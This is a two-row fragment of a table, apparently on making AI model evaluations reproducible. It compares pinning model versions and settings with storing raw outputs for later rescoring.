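| Pinned version and settings | May put some models at a disadvantage, and some don't allow it | Strong for as long as the version is available | The exact version, all settings, and the software that ran the model |
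| Stored outputs | Lets others mark every model's answers by the same new standard | Allows rescoring after a model is withdrawn, but not new runs | The raw answers, the marks, the scoring code, and any grader's version and prompt |
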